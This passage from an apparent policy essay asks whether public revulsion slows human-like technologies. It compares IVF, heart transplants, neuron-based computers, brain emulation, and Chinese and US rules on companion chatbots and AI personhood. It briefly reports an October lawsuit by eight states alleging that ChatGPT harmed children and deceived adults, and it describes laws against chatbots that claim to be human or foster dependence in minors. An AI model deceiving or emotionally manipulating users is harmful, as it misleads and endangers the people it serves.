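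Years of discussion don't seem to be enough to make a technology acceptable when people can't see anyone who has benefited from it. Human cloning has been in the news since 1997, but there is no cloned child for anyone to meet, and Gallup found that 7 percent of Americans considered it morally acceptable in 2001 and 8 percent in 2025. Familiarity with IVF also didn't make every related practice acceptable. Kovacs and colleagues found that Australians' approval of donating spare embryos to other couples rose from 45 to 65 percent between 1982 and 1993, while their approval of paid surrogacy stayed at about 30 percent.

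Some of the original objections to IVF persist. In the 2024 Gallup poll, only 49 percent of Americans found it acceptable to destroy frozen embryos left over from IVF. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF*, a quarter of adults wanted to make destroying IVF embryos illegal. According to The Conversation, the US government was still withholding money for IVF research about four decades after Louise Brown's birth. Private clinics grew without federal money because patients were willing to pay.

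### Heart transplantation

Christiaan Barnard transplanted the first human heart in Cape Town in December 1967. Surgeons elsewhere rushed to follow, and Columbia University's *50 Years of Heart Transplants* counts 104 operations in 1968. Only 10 of those patients survived. In 1970, surgeons performed just 18 heart transplants worldwide.

This was mostly a medical failure, though on a graph it would look like a moral backlash. Fox and Swazey, who studied the period, describe a dispute about whether the operation was developed enough to use on patients. The Montreal Heart Institute suspended its programme in January 1969. A few centres continued, including Stanford, where doctors learned to detect rejection by taking small samples of heart tissue. From about 1980, the drug ciclosporin helped to prevent rejection, and about four in five patients at Stanford then survived the first year. The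 number of operations worldwide grew from about 100 in 1980 to 4,000 in 1990. *Heart transplantation*, a later history, puts the yearly total at more than 3,000.

Moral unease did matter in one respect, because many people doubted that heart donors were dead. Surgeons took hearts from people whose brains had stopped working but whose bodies were still warm. In Japan, prosecutors investigated the surgeon who performed the country's first heart transplant in 1968, and nobody there performed another until 1999, after a new law had recognised brain death for organ donation. Other countries settled the definition of death sooner, and their programmes were ready to expand when anti-rejection drugs improved. Regulation therefore helped transplantation by answering the objection that donors were still alive.

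### Which feature goes with delay

| Technology | Closeness to people | Revulsion | Visible benefit | Substitute | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in Europe | None | Strong, mixed with distrust of regulators | Little for shoppers | Ordinary crops | Yes, but not worldwide |
| Nuclear power | None | Strong, but more fear than disgust | Little, since all electricity is alike | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Yes, in some countries |
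| Mirror bacteria | None | Hardly any; experts feared harm | None yet | Single mirror molecules, for drugs | Too early to tell |
| IVF | Human embryos | Considerable before 1978 | Healthy babies | None for many couples | No, except in US federal research |
| Heart transplantation | Human organs | Some, over the definition of death | Few survivors at first, many after 1980 | None for most patients | About a decade, mainly medical; three in Japan |

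Among these technologies, closeness to humans predicts delay poorly. The two that opponents held back longest are not human-like at all, while IVF spread despite using human embryos. The lack of a visible benefit correlates best with delay. IVF gives a couple a baby they can show on television, whereas nobody can identify a person whose life was saved because a reactor replaced a coal plant. AI Impacts noticed a similar imbalance among regulators, who are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful.

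The availability of a substitute predicts delay almost as well as visible benefit does, because people can more easily reject a technology when something else serves the same purpose. Heart transplants help separate the two. Dying patients never had a good alternative, yet the operation nearly disappeared while most recipients died, and returned once recipients began to survive. But substitutes must matter too, since American research on embryonic stem cells recovered within a few years without curing any patients.

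On this evidence, brain emulation would be vulnerable to backlash mainly because it has no users. Opinion could change quickly once it helped its first patient. Data centres might be similarly vulnerable if their neighbours saw few of the benefits. Brain emulation also hasn't been built yet, and AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that governments can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading.

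The fear still has some support, because resistance to GM crops and nuclear power varied greatly between countries, while scientists almost everywhere avoid cloning people or editing the genes of babies. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that countries have held back from such work without explicitly coordinating, even though it might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Revulsion at altering people may therefore spread between countries more easily than fear of reactors. But medical risk and weak demand also held back cloning, and they may explain much of the restraint.

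### The technologies that nobody remembers

A handful of famous cases can't show how often backlash works. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts collected examples by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then chose a promising one to investigate. This method can show that people sometimes give up a valuable technology for ethical reasons, but not how often they try to stop one and fail, because failures don't qualify for the collection.

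*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, lists three cases the group had investigated by October 2023: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers. Only the trials involve experiments on people. The group also listed plausible cases it had not investigated, including GM crops, human genetic engineering and airships, and did not consider that longer list complete. Even in the three investigated cases, it was unclear who could have profited, which AI Impacts considered the biggest reason to doubt that anyone had passed up a technology despite a strong incentive to pursue it.

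Abandoned technologies are also easy to overlook. If stigma ends a line of research early, it may leave no product, protest or date for historians to find. Grace points out that an outsider can hardly tell whether an embarrassing field is hopeless or whether respectable scientists are wrong to avoid it. This could hide evidence that backlash slows human-like technologies more than others. If revulsion stops them while they are still ideas, the well-known controversies will mostly concern technologies that looked harmless enough to get started.

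The opposite mistake is to blame backlash for delays that had more ordinary causes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. There was no campaign against penicillin, but if there had been, historians might well have blamed it for the eleven-year delay.

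Five cases are too few to isolate a cause. Four features that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of them. Anyone who looks for alien technologies that met resistance, and intimate ones that won acceptance, will also find some of each. A fairer test would start with every technology that churches, newspapers and politicians condemned in a particular year, such as 1970, and follow each one forward, including those since forgotten.

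## Computers made of human neurons and brain emulation research

Biological computing and whole brain emulation are recent enough that we can watch the reaction to them develop, rather than picking out famous controversies in hindsight. They are also the most literally human-like kinds of AI, so if revulsion slows human-like AI, the effect should be easiest to find here.

There are few signs so far that moral backlash has slowed either field. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, sells computers that contain living human neurons and has filled a small data centre with them. Ethicists have called for oversight, but their proposals have not led to a binding restriction. In emulation research, the best-known case of public condemnation ended a start-up's partnership with a university. Both fields are progressing slowly, mostly because the work is difficult and attracts little money.

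### How neurons on a chip play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022) connected flat layers of neurons to a version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a moving ball. Some came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Electrodes in a chip beneath the neurons recorded the brief change in voltage around a neuron when it fired, and could also deliver a small pulse that made nearby neurons fire.

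Eight electrodes supplied the ball's position. The ball's height determined which electrode was used, and its distance from the paddle determined the pulse rate, which ranged from 4 to 40 a second. Software measured the firing in two other areas of the chip. Activity in one moved the paddle up, and activity in the other moved it down. The researchers had assigned these areas arbitrarily, so a culture could play well only if its pattern of firing changed.

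Neurons in a dish have no appetite that a reward could satisfy, so the researchers relied on the free energy principle, a theory associated with their co-author Karl Friston. It predicts that living systems act in ways that make their sensations less surprising. After a hit, every electrode delivered the same short burst of pulses. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and the ball set off again in a random direction. If the theory was right, the neurons' firing should shift towards patterns that led to hits.

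Both human and mouse cultures had longer rallies in the next fifteen minutes of each session than in the first five. Chips without cells did not improve, and neither did cultures that received no information about the ball. The human cultures began worse than the mouse ones and finished slightly ahead. In a further experiment, cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback after a miss didn't improve either. Even with feedback, the researchers found no significant gain from one day to the next over three days of testing, so it isn't clear how much of the learning lasted.

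### The argument over "sentience"

Most of the criticism concerned the word "sentience" in the paper's title. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Most people take sentience to mean the ability to feel, but a neuron culture can meet the paper's definition without feeling anything.

In the same journal, thirty scientists disputed the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. Their paper, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), described favourable media coverage and "a widespread negative reaction from the scientific community". Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentient" in a modest, technical sense. By their own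 analysis, less than 9 percent of the response to their work was negative, including fears about the creation of "zombies". Both descriptions could be accurate, since neuroscientists are a small part of the audience for news about brain cells playing video games.

The critics thought the title exaggerated how much of a mind the cells had, which is almost the opposite of being horrified by them. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) told the public not to worry, because the cultures showed "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

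Some ethicists did raise a moral objection. *Playing Brains* argued that under the free energy principle, the researchers' own theory, a system built to avoid unpredictable stimulation might be capable of something like suffering. It concluded that such work should proceed with caution. People can share this concern for the cells without finding the machine disgusting.

Cortical Labs has prepared for public unease but doesn't hide what its machines contain. In New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*, its chief scientist, Brett Kagan, said that using human cells makes people "feel unsure" about the technology. The company recruited some of its more vocal early critics to write about the ethics with it. But New Atlas noted that the company had also emphasized the idea of sentience in its advertising, and its website now offers customers "Actual Intelligence"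 and "real neurons". The company presumably doesn't expect disgust to drive buyers away, or it would say less about the neurons.

### From a dish to a data centre

Cortical Labs' commercial machine, the CL1, is about the size of a shoebox and has a list price of $35,000. Customers can also rent time on one over the internet. On 10 March 2026, the company launched a facility in Melbourne with 120 CL1s. According to Information Age, each contains around 200,000 brain cells, which makes 24 million in total. A human brain has nearly 90 billion neurons, about 3,700 times as many, and the Melbourne cells are divided among separate machines.

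The company makes its neurons from stem cells derived from donated blood, so it doesn't need embryos. Shinya Yamanaka was looking for cells that opponents of embryo research could accept, and his work had the side effect of making computers built from human cells easier to defend.

A larger site in Singapore is at an early stage. Cortical Labs and the data centre operator DayOne planned it for up to about 1,000 machines, and Cortical Labs' founder, Hon Weng Chong, hoped it would start to take shape around September 2026. On 6 August, the partners and the National University of Singapore's medical school showed a prototype rack of 20 machines to about 80 guests, according to Stan's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026). IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports that the rack holds 16 million neurons. That is 800,000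 per machine, four times the figure given for Melbourne, so either the machines differ or the neurons were counted differently.

The partners promote the technology as a way to save electricity. Cortical Labs says each CL1 draws about 25 watts, so 1,000 of them would need about 25 kilowatts, while a single high-density rack of AI chips can use more than 100 kilowatts. But Stan points out that the partners' announcement contained no energy figures. Low power alone doesn't make a computer efficient. Efficiency depends on how much electricity each kind of machine needs for the same task, and a CL1 can't yet do most tasks.

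### What the machines can do

In early 2026, a developer working with Cortical Labs trained a CL1 to play the shooting game Doom within days. Kagan said the cells play "a lot like a beginner who's never seen a computer". They sometimes find and shoot enemies, but their character dies often.

Other researchers use organoids, whose cells organise themselves into brain-like structures instead of spreading out in a single layer. The difference matters for ability and ethics, but people often overlook it, and even some researchers have called the Pong cultures an organoid. Nature (2024) reported that in December 2023 a team described Brainoware, a computer that combined an organoid with electronic circuits and could perform voice recognition. UC Santa Cruz's *Effort aims to uncover the learning and reasoning potential of brain organoids* (2025) announced $1.9 million to test whether organoids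 can solve tasks in real time.

*Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, October 2026) reports one of the most recent results. The researchers slid a robotic touch sensor over the 26 letters of Braille and converted each reading into pulses for eight electrodes beneath an organoid half a millimetre wide. From how often the organoid fired at each electrode, an ordinary statistical program identified the letter correctly 61 percent of the time with one organoid and 83 percent with three, compared with about 4 percent for guessing.

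The organoids may have contributed very little to this. When the researchers left them out and gave the pulse settings directly to the same program, it identified 82 percent of the letters. The three-organoid version handled errors in the data better, scoring 68 to 83 percent compared with 55 to 67 percent for the direct version. But the researchers added those errors after the organoids had responded, so the tissue never processed them. Having readings from three organoids also gave the program more spare information. The organoids received no feedback, so any learning took place in the program.

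The team rented its organoids remotely from a second company, FinalSpark. In December 2025, FinalSpark's *First Publication from a Neuroplatform User* (2025) announced an earlier version of the Braille work. The title suggests that outside customers had produced few results by then.

Moral objections may grow stronger as neuron-based computers improve. The stem cell researcher Alysson Muotri told Min, in *Can brain cells run computers?*, that he saw no major ethical problem with flat networks of neurons, but also no major advantage over silicon. He expected more from organoids but thought their anatomy could "generate some kind of experience in a dish". If he is right, today's products are acceptable partly because they are simple, and a company that wants a more capable machine would have to build the kind most likely to disturb people.

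### Calls for oversight

Organoid research has already caused some unease, mostly over medical experiments. According to WBHM's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease*, members of the public were uncomfortable when the Stanford psychiatrist Sergiu Pasca's laboratory recreated a human pain pathway and transplanted a human organoid into a rat's brain. Pasca and the law professor Hank Greely then organised a meeting of about 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and journalists at Asilomar in California, from 10 to 12 November 2025. Scientists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering.

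The meeting's report, Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), concludes that present organoids are unlikely to be sentient. They lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that many researchers consider essential for consciousness in mammals. Unless transplanted, they also can't sense or act on the world. But the largest contain one to two million neurons, comparable to a bee's brain, and scientists increasingly suspect that bees are sentient. Organoids can't grow beyond a few millimetres without blood vessels, and several teams are trying to remove that limit.

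The participants wanted someone to monitor the field continuously, because ethics committees review one proposal at a time and professional bodies revise their guidelines only every few years. They suggested mandatory ethical review for organoids above some threshold of size or complexity, but they did not want bans. Collins, in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*, reports a broad feeling that "bright lines" could deprive patients of new treatments. Patient advocates argued this strongly, according to Stanford Medicine's *Considering assembloids and organoids*, and their presence helps explain why the participants were so reluctant to prohibit anything. Biological computing uses similar tissue, but uses such as playing Doom offer patients no treatment, so it might not get the same protection if opinion turned against it.

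In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) published its proposals on 12 May. It too concluded that present organoids lack the complexity associated with sentience. It called for guidance on best practice, a central record of research, better information for people who donate tissue, and public discussion of where any red lines should lie. In the first of its nine recommendations, the council asks the government to explore future laws for new biotechnologies in general. At a follow-up meeting in July, researchers and funders agreed to form an alliance that would write the guidance, according to the British Neuroscience Association (BNA, 2026).

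Much of this activity aims to prevent a backlash. The Nuffield Council warned that a sudden scientific advance could provoke politicians to overreact and halt useful research. In a radio report on WVXU (2025), the bioethicist Insoo Hyun argued for guidelines and government oversight so that, in the reporter's words, organoid research "doesn't harm or horrify people". Industry is also involved through Kagan, who co-wrote the recommendations in Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*.

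Donors' consent, which Nature discussed in July 2026, could cause more practical difficulty than sentience, because a donor can object today. Someone who gave blood for research on epilepsy may not want a company to rent out neurons that carry their genes. Stricter consent rules could make some existing cell lines unusable, but they would hardly stop the industry. Kagan told Min that a little blood or skin provides an indefinite supply of cells, so a company would need only a few willing donors.

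In March 2026, a critic of the new data centres made the most confrontational proposal, an immediate moratorium on the commercial use of neural tissue for computing. Research could continue in regulated settings. The critic didn't believe that existing machines were sentient, but feared that investors would resist any evidence that later ones were, because their money would depend on denying it. The critic planned to approach regulators, donors, DayOne's investors and the banks preparing its sale of shares. This plan resembles Geoffrey Miller's prediction that stigma would spread to a company's financiers. The critic expected religious and political groups to join in, but admitted that there had been no serious opposition so far. DayOne and its partners unveiled the Singapore rack five months later.

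None of these efforts has led to a binding restriction. Some general rules apply, such as those on donated tissue and laboratory animals, and the UK's Health Research Authority covers organoid research if it involves people or their tissue (HRA, 2026). But no new law or guideline has forced anyone to shut down a biological computer.

### Why biological computing is still small

Cortical Labs found a university and a large data centre operator willing to appear publicly with its machines. If revulsion were holding the field back, we would expect companies to lose partners or struggle to find sites. The company's visible problems are more practical. Chong describes keeping the cells alive as laborious, since each machine needs nutrients and waste removal, and staff must replace the tubing every five to six months. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne*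 (2026) describes the technology as years or decades away from challenging mainstream chips.

Some investors may have turned the company down because the product disgusted them, and they would have had no reason to say so publicly. But most investors would avoid a product that can't yet outperform an ordinary computer, even if it didn't disgust them.

A backlash against human cells might not push researchers towards conventional AI. In the Pong experiment, mouse cultures learned almost as well as human ones. A company that faced a ban on human neurons could switch to mouse neurons and keep its chips, software and staff. It would lose the ability to study human diseases and drugs, which Kagan considers the most promising short-term use, but a customer who only wanted a computer might not care.

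### Nectome and the ethics of emulation

Emulation research offers a clearer example of stigma. In March 2018, MIT Technology Review reported on Nectome, a start-up that wanted to preserve brains well enough for future scientists to recover their memories. Nectome planned to connect terminally ill customers to a machine that would kill them by pumping embalming chemicals through the arteries of the neck while they were under anaesthetic. Twenty-five people had paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join a waiting list. The company also had a federal research grant of about $960,000, which partly funded work in the laboratory of Edward Boyden, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

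Several neuroscientists accused MIT of lending credibility to a false promise. Within weeks, MIT said it would end its contract with Nectome, citing the company's scientific premises and public statements. MIT also said nobody knew whether any method could preserve everything that memory and the mind depend on.

MIT dropped Nectome soon after bad publicity, much as Miller's theory predicts. But the episode is weak evidence of revulsion at copying minds. Offering to kill customers for an unproven benefit would have caused outrage whatever the benefit was, and MIT's stated reasons were about science. The damage to research was also small. Nectome continued to work on preservation, and Boyden remained a leading figure in brain mapping. His laboratory had invented expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue so that ordinary microscopes can show finer detail. The technique is now one of the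 main hopes for mapping large brains cheaply.

*Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), by Anders Sandberg, considers the moral problems of emulation before they arise, starting with animals because researchers will copy those first. An emulated mouse might suffer, and nobody knows how to check, so Sandberg proposes that researchers assume an emulation could have any mental property of the original animal and treat it accordingly. If an experiment would require painkillers in a living mouse, the emulated mouse should get a virtual equivalent. This might work better than a drug, since the experimenter could switch off the simulated response to pain. Emulations could also replace living animals in some experiments.

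Human emulations raise harder problems. Early ones would probably be flawed, so a volunteer might wake up with something like brain damage, or the emulation might be a person who could suffer but not communicate. If the scan destroyed the brain, the law might treat the volunteer as dead and the copy as property. Anyone with access to the computer could copy, edit or delete the emulation without its consent. Sandberg treats these risks as reasons for careful policy, not for stopping the research. His arguments concern harm to the emulation and would apply even if nobody found uploading repugnant. Opponents could use the same risks to argue for a ban, but the worst of them are still too remote for a legislature to regulate.

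### What holds emulation back

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of the field's technical state. It distinguishes an emulation, which must reproduce the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to reproduce the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would contain the memory or report that it was missing.

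How far researchers have got with recording living brains and mapping dead ones varies greatly between species.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
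| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1% |
| Human | Nearly 90 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Tiny areas, in patients |

Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings of whole brains are usually too slow to catch individual firings, and they last only minutes or hours. Scientists can take as long as they need to slice and photograph a dead brain, but light and electrodes can reach only part of a living one. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect recording whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope researchers can learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which nobody can do reliably yet.

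Computing power is a smaller obstacle to brain emulation than the lack of data to put into the model, at least for a mouse. A simple model of a mouse brain would need one or two terabytes of memory, about as much as four to seven of the largest AI chips hold, although moving data between the chips would slow the model down.

Mapping brains has become much cheaper. The first worm map cost roughly $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $9 trillion, and both figures are probably too low because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled. If the price fell by the same factor again, a human map would still cost about $55 billion. That would not include recordings of neural activity or the chemical signals that most present models omit.

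Far less money than this is available. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. At $200,000 each, 500 people would cost $100 million a year. Much of the relevant neuroscience depends on public programmes with other aims. Funding for the largest American one, the BRAIN Initiative, fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. This was mainly because extra money that Congress had approved in 2016 ended as scheduled, not because of moral objections to the research.

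Moral objections can't be the main reason researchers haven't emulated a human brain, because they haven't finished emulating a roundworm either, and hardly anyone would be horrified by a copy of a worm. The roundworm has only 302 neurons, and scientists published its wiring in 1986. Its biology is also a respectable subject, so a laboratory can work on it without mentioning mind uploading. Yet after forty years, models of the worm reproduce only some of its behaviour.

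Stigma could still have some effect in such a small field. Zanichelli and colleagues note that each person's presence or absence can shape its direction, so a few embarrassed professors or nervous donors might matter. Their report left out ethical and social questions, so we can't infer anything from the fact that it doesn't mention revulsion. Participants in the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop did mention moral barriers, though they said more about money and credibility. If stigma has kept away half of the people who would otherwise have joined, the field would have had 1,000 people without it. A field that size would probably make faster progress on worms and flies, but it would still have no way to record the activity of a whole mammalian brain.

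## Laws and company rules against human-like chatbots

At least a dozen governments now regulate chatbots that act like people, while there are still no binding restrictions specifically on computers made of human neurons. The chatbots are human-like only in how they talk, remember personal details and express affection. In China and several American states, a service that behaves this way must follow rules that don't apply to a customer service bot, even if both run on the same model.

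### China's rules on human-like services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. On 10 April 2026, it and four other government bodies issued the final rules, called the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July.

The draft applied to any product that simulates human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles, and that interacts emotionally with people. Singer and Sheehan (2026) point out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that nearly every public chatbot could fit this description, since most will respond emotionally if a user prompts them to. The final definition is narrower. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction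 Services* (2026), it covers only ongoing emotional interaction, and the Measures expressly exclude services without it, such as customer service, factual question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research. A company that uses the same language model for a companion app and a customer service chatbot therefore has the new duties only for the companion app.

The company must assess the service's safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that it has done so. The company must also tell users that they are talking to AI, remind those who show signs of dependence after every two hours of continuous use, and let users leave as soon as they ask. It may not design the service to replace real relationships. If a user seems at risk of suicide, it must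 intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors may not have virtual partners or family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service.

These rules add to China's existing rules for generative AI, so the human-like version of a product must meet more legal requirements than the task version. No other law separates the two so clearly. The fines are small, at most about $30,000 even when a violation endangers someone's life, but regulators can also stop a service from registering new users or order the company to close it.

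The Measures stem from concern about young people's dependence on technology and have little to do with disgust. Singer and Sheehan connect them to China's long campaign against young people's addiction to video games and the internet, neither of which resembles a person. They also note that the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the American service Character.AI often comes up in Chinese policy discussions. China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026), quoted a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people.

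*New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Measures encourage companies to expand human-like services in childcare, companionship for the elderly and support for people with special needs. This is the strongest evidence against revulsion as the motive for the rules, because a government that found artificial companions repulsive would be unlikely to encourage their use with children and elderly people.

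Still, the regulators consider resemblance to a person risky. The law firm Han Kun (2026) groups the Measures with draft rules on digital humans and new standards for humanoid robots, which Chinese authorities published within a few weeks of one another. It describes a shared concern that human-like behaviour will make people emotionally dependent. Officials can worry about this while finding the behaviour charming themselves, and presumably it draws users in because many of them find it charming.

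### American laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was an early American model for regulating companion chatbots. A company must disclose that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it is human, and it must direct suicidal users to a crisis service. Every three hours, it must remind minors that the chatbot is AI and suggest a break. People can sue for $1,000 per violation.

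Oregon and Washington passed laws in March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's goes further in restricting human-like behaviour. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* explains that, under Washington's law, a chatbot may not claim to be human, and that with minors it may not imitate a romantic relationship, praise the user excessively or encourage isolation from family. Oregon's law forbids a chatbot to "simulate emotional dependence" with a minor but does not define the phrase.

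Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Most of the laws limit sexual or romantic talk, emotional manipulation and claims to be human or sentient when the user is a minor, and most exempt customer service, business productivity and research tools, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). These exemptions closely resemble China's exclusions. Arizona's governor vetoed a companion chatbot bill.

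The two largest of these states tightened their rules in the autumn. Among several chatbot measures, California now requires developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). On 28 October, New York's governor signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, including suggestions that the chatbot is real. The state's attorney general can sue for damages and to have the chatbot shut down and its data destroyed (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). This law, too, takes effect on 1 January.

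Congress has passed no comparable law. The GUARD Act, introduced by Senator Josh Hawley, would ban AI companions for minors, require every chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, and impose criminal penalties for sexual conduct with minors or for urging them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups consider the bill's language too broad. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed a different framework, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June. The House has passed its own package of online safety bills, which several senators call "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

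Supporters of these bills talk mainly about dead and injured children. Medill News Service (2026) describes Hawley sharing testimonials from bereaved families who had come to watch the vote. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) quotes Curtis on "unhealthy emotional dependence". This is moral backlash against what the products did to children. In the same month as its new chatbot rules, California also restricted addictive social media features for users under 16, even though features such as video feeds don't imitate people.

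Concern for child safety could also be a respectable way to express distaste for intimacy between people and machines, much as some early critics of IVF may have argued from risk because it sounded better than disgust. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns of "moral panic" and argues that every new technology sets off a reflex to protect children. Statutes don't reveal legislators' private feelings, but if legislators objected to artificial partners as such, we would expect some of them to have banned the product for adults. Adults may still have an AI girlfriend in all of these states. The rules on deception also suggest that disgust isn't the motive, since they require only a disclosure, which wouldn't reassure someone who finds an artificial lover disgusting.

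The exemptions are harder to apply than they look because people also bring their emotions to apps that aren't marketed as companions. California and Washington define a companion by what the system can do, so their laws could cover a tutoring tool or a general-purpose chatbot. In October, eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, its general assistant, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are helping to draft state rules while seeking exemptions for some of their key products, which suggests that they see being classed as human-like as a burden.

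### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Other laws bar AI from ever being a legal person, an entity that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts four states with such bans: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's governor signed the most recent in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March. A Kentucky legislator announced another proposal in September.

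Some of these bills had little to do with AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) traces a bill in Washington State to a local vote that gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. The bill's sponsor wanted to stop what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda", and the bill denied legal status to AI along with weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. Bills in South Carolina and Missouri list the same eleven categories, and all three took their definitions from Utah's law.

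Ohio's House Bill 469 comes closer to defending human uniqueness. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and stop anyone from marrying one. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans bear God's image. News From The States quoted him as saying that being able to speak would not make a donkey human. Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and complained that people were trying to marry AI companions, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

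Both sponsors also had the practical worry that people or companies would escape responsibility by blaming AI. Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) summarises Claggett's aim as outlawing "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence, and Maynard wanted to prevent companies from blaming accidents on their software. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that the Kentucky proposal would likewise stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

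"Imago dei" is the nearest thing to revulsion at human-likeness in any of these debates. It resembles the resentment that Stein and Ohler predicted among people who see humanity as the pride of creation. But the laws do almost nothing to slow human-like products, since a company can still sell the same artificial girlfriend after a personhood ban. The bills also don't single out human-like AI. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any system capable of "simulating humanlike cognitive functions", including learning or problem solving, which would cover a program that detects credit card fraud. The bill was still in a House committee when the Ohio General Assembly last updated its status page.

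A law can discourage research without banning it. According to The Regulatory Review, in 1996 the US Congress barred the government's disease control agency from using its funds to promote gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, but funding for it fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years. The article acknowledges that state personhood bills don't address research budgets. If the bills discouraged research in a similar way, they would probably reduce research into whether AI can feel, rather than the development of AI that acts as if it does.

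The personhood laws could also treat human biological material differently from human-like behaviour. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah have laws that deny personhood to AI and laws that declare embryos to be people, and asks how legislators justify the difference. If they based personhood on human genes, a dish of human neurons would come closer to qualifying than even a very articulate chatbot.

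| Rule | What brings a system under it | Status | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Imitating a person in ongoing emotional interaction | In force since July 2026 | Emotional dependence; harm to minors |
| California SB 243 | Being able to sustain a human-like relationship | In force since January 2026 | Harm to minors; deception |
| Oregon and Washington laws | Human-like relationships, with different definitions | In force from January 2027 | Harm to minors; deception |
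| New York's October 2026 law | Companion features used with minors | In force from January 2027 | Harm to minors |
| GUARD Act | Companions for minors; some duties for all chatbots | Approved by a Senate committee | Suicide and sexual exploitation of minors |
| Personhood bans in four states | Being AI at all | Enacted | Accountability; human status |

### What companies have changed themselves

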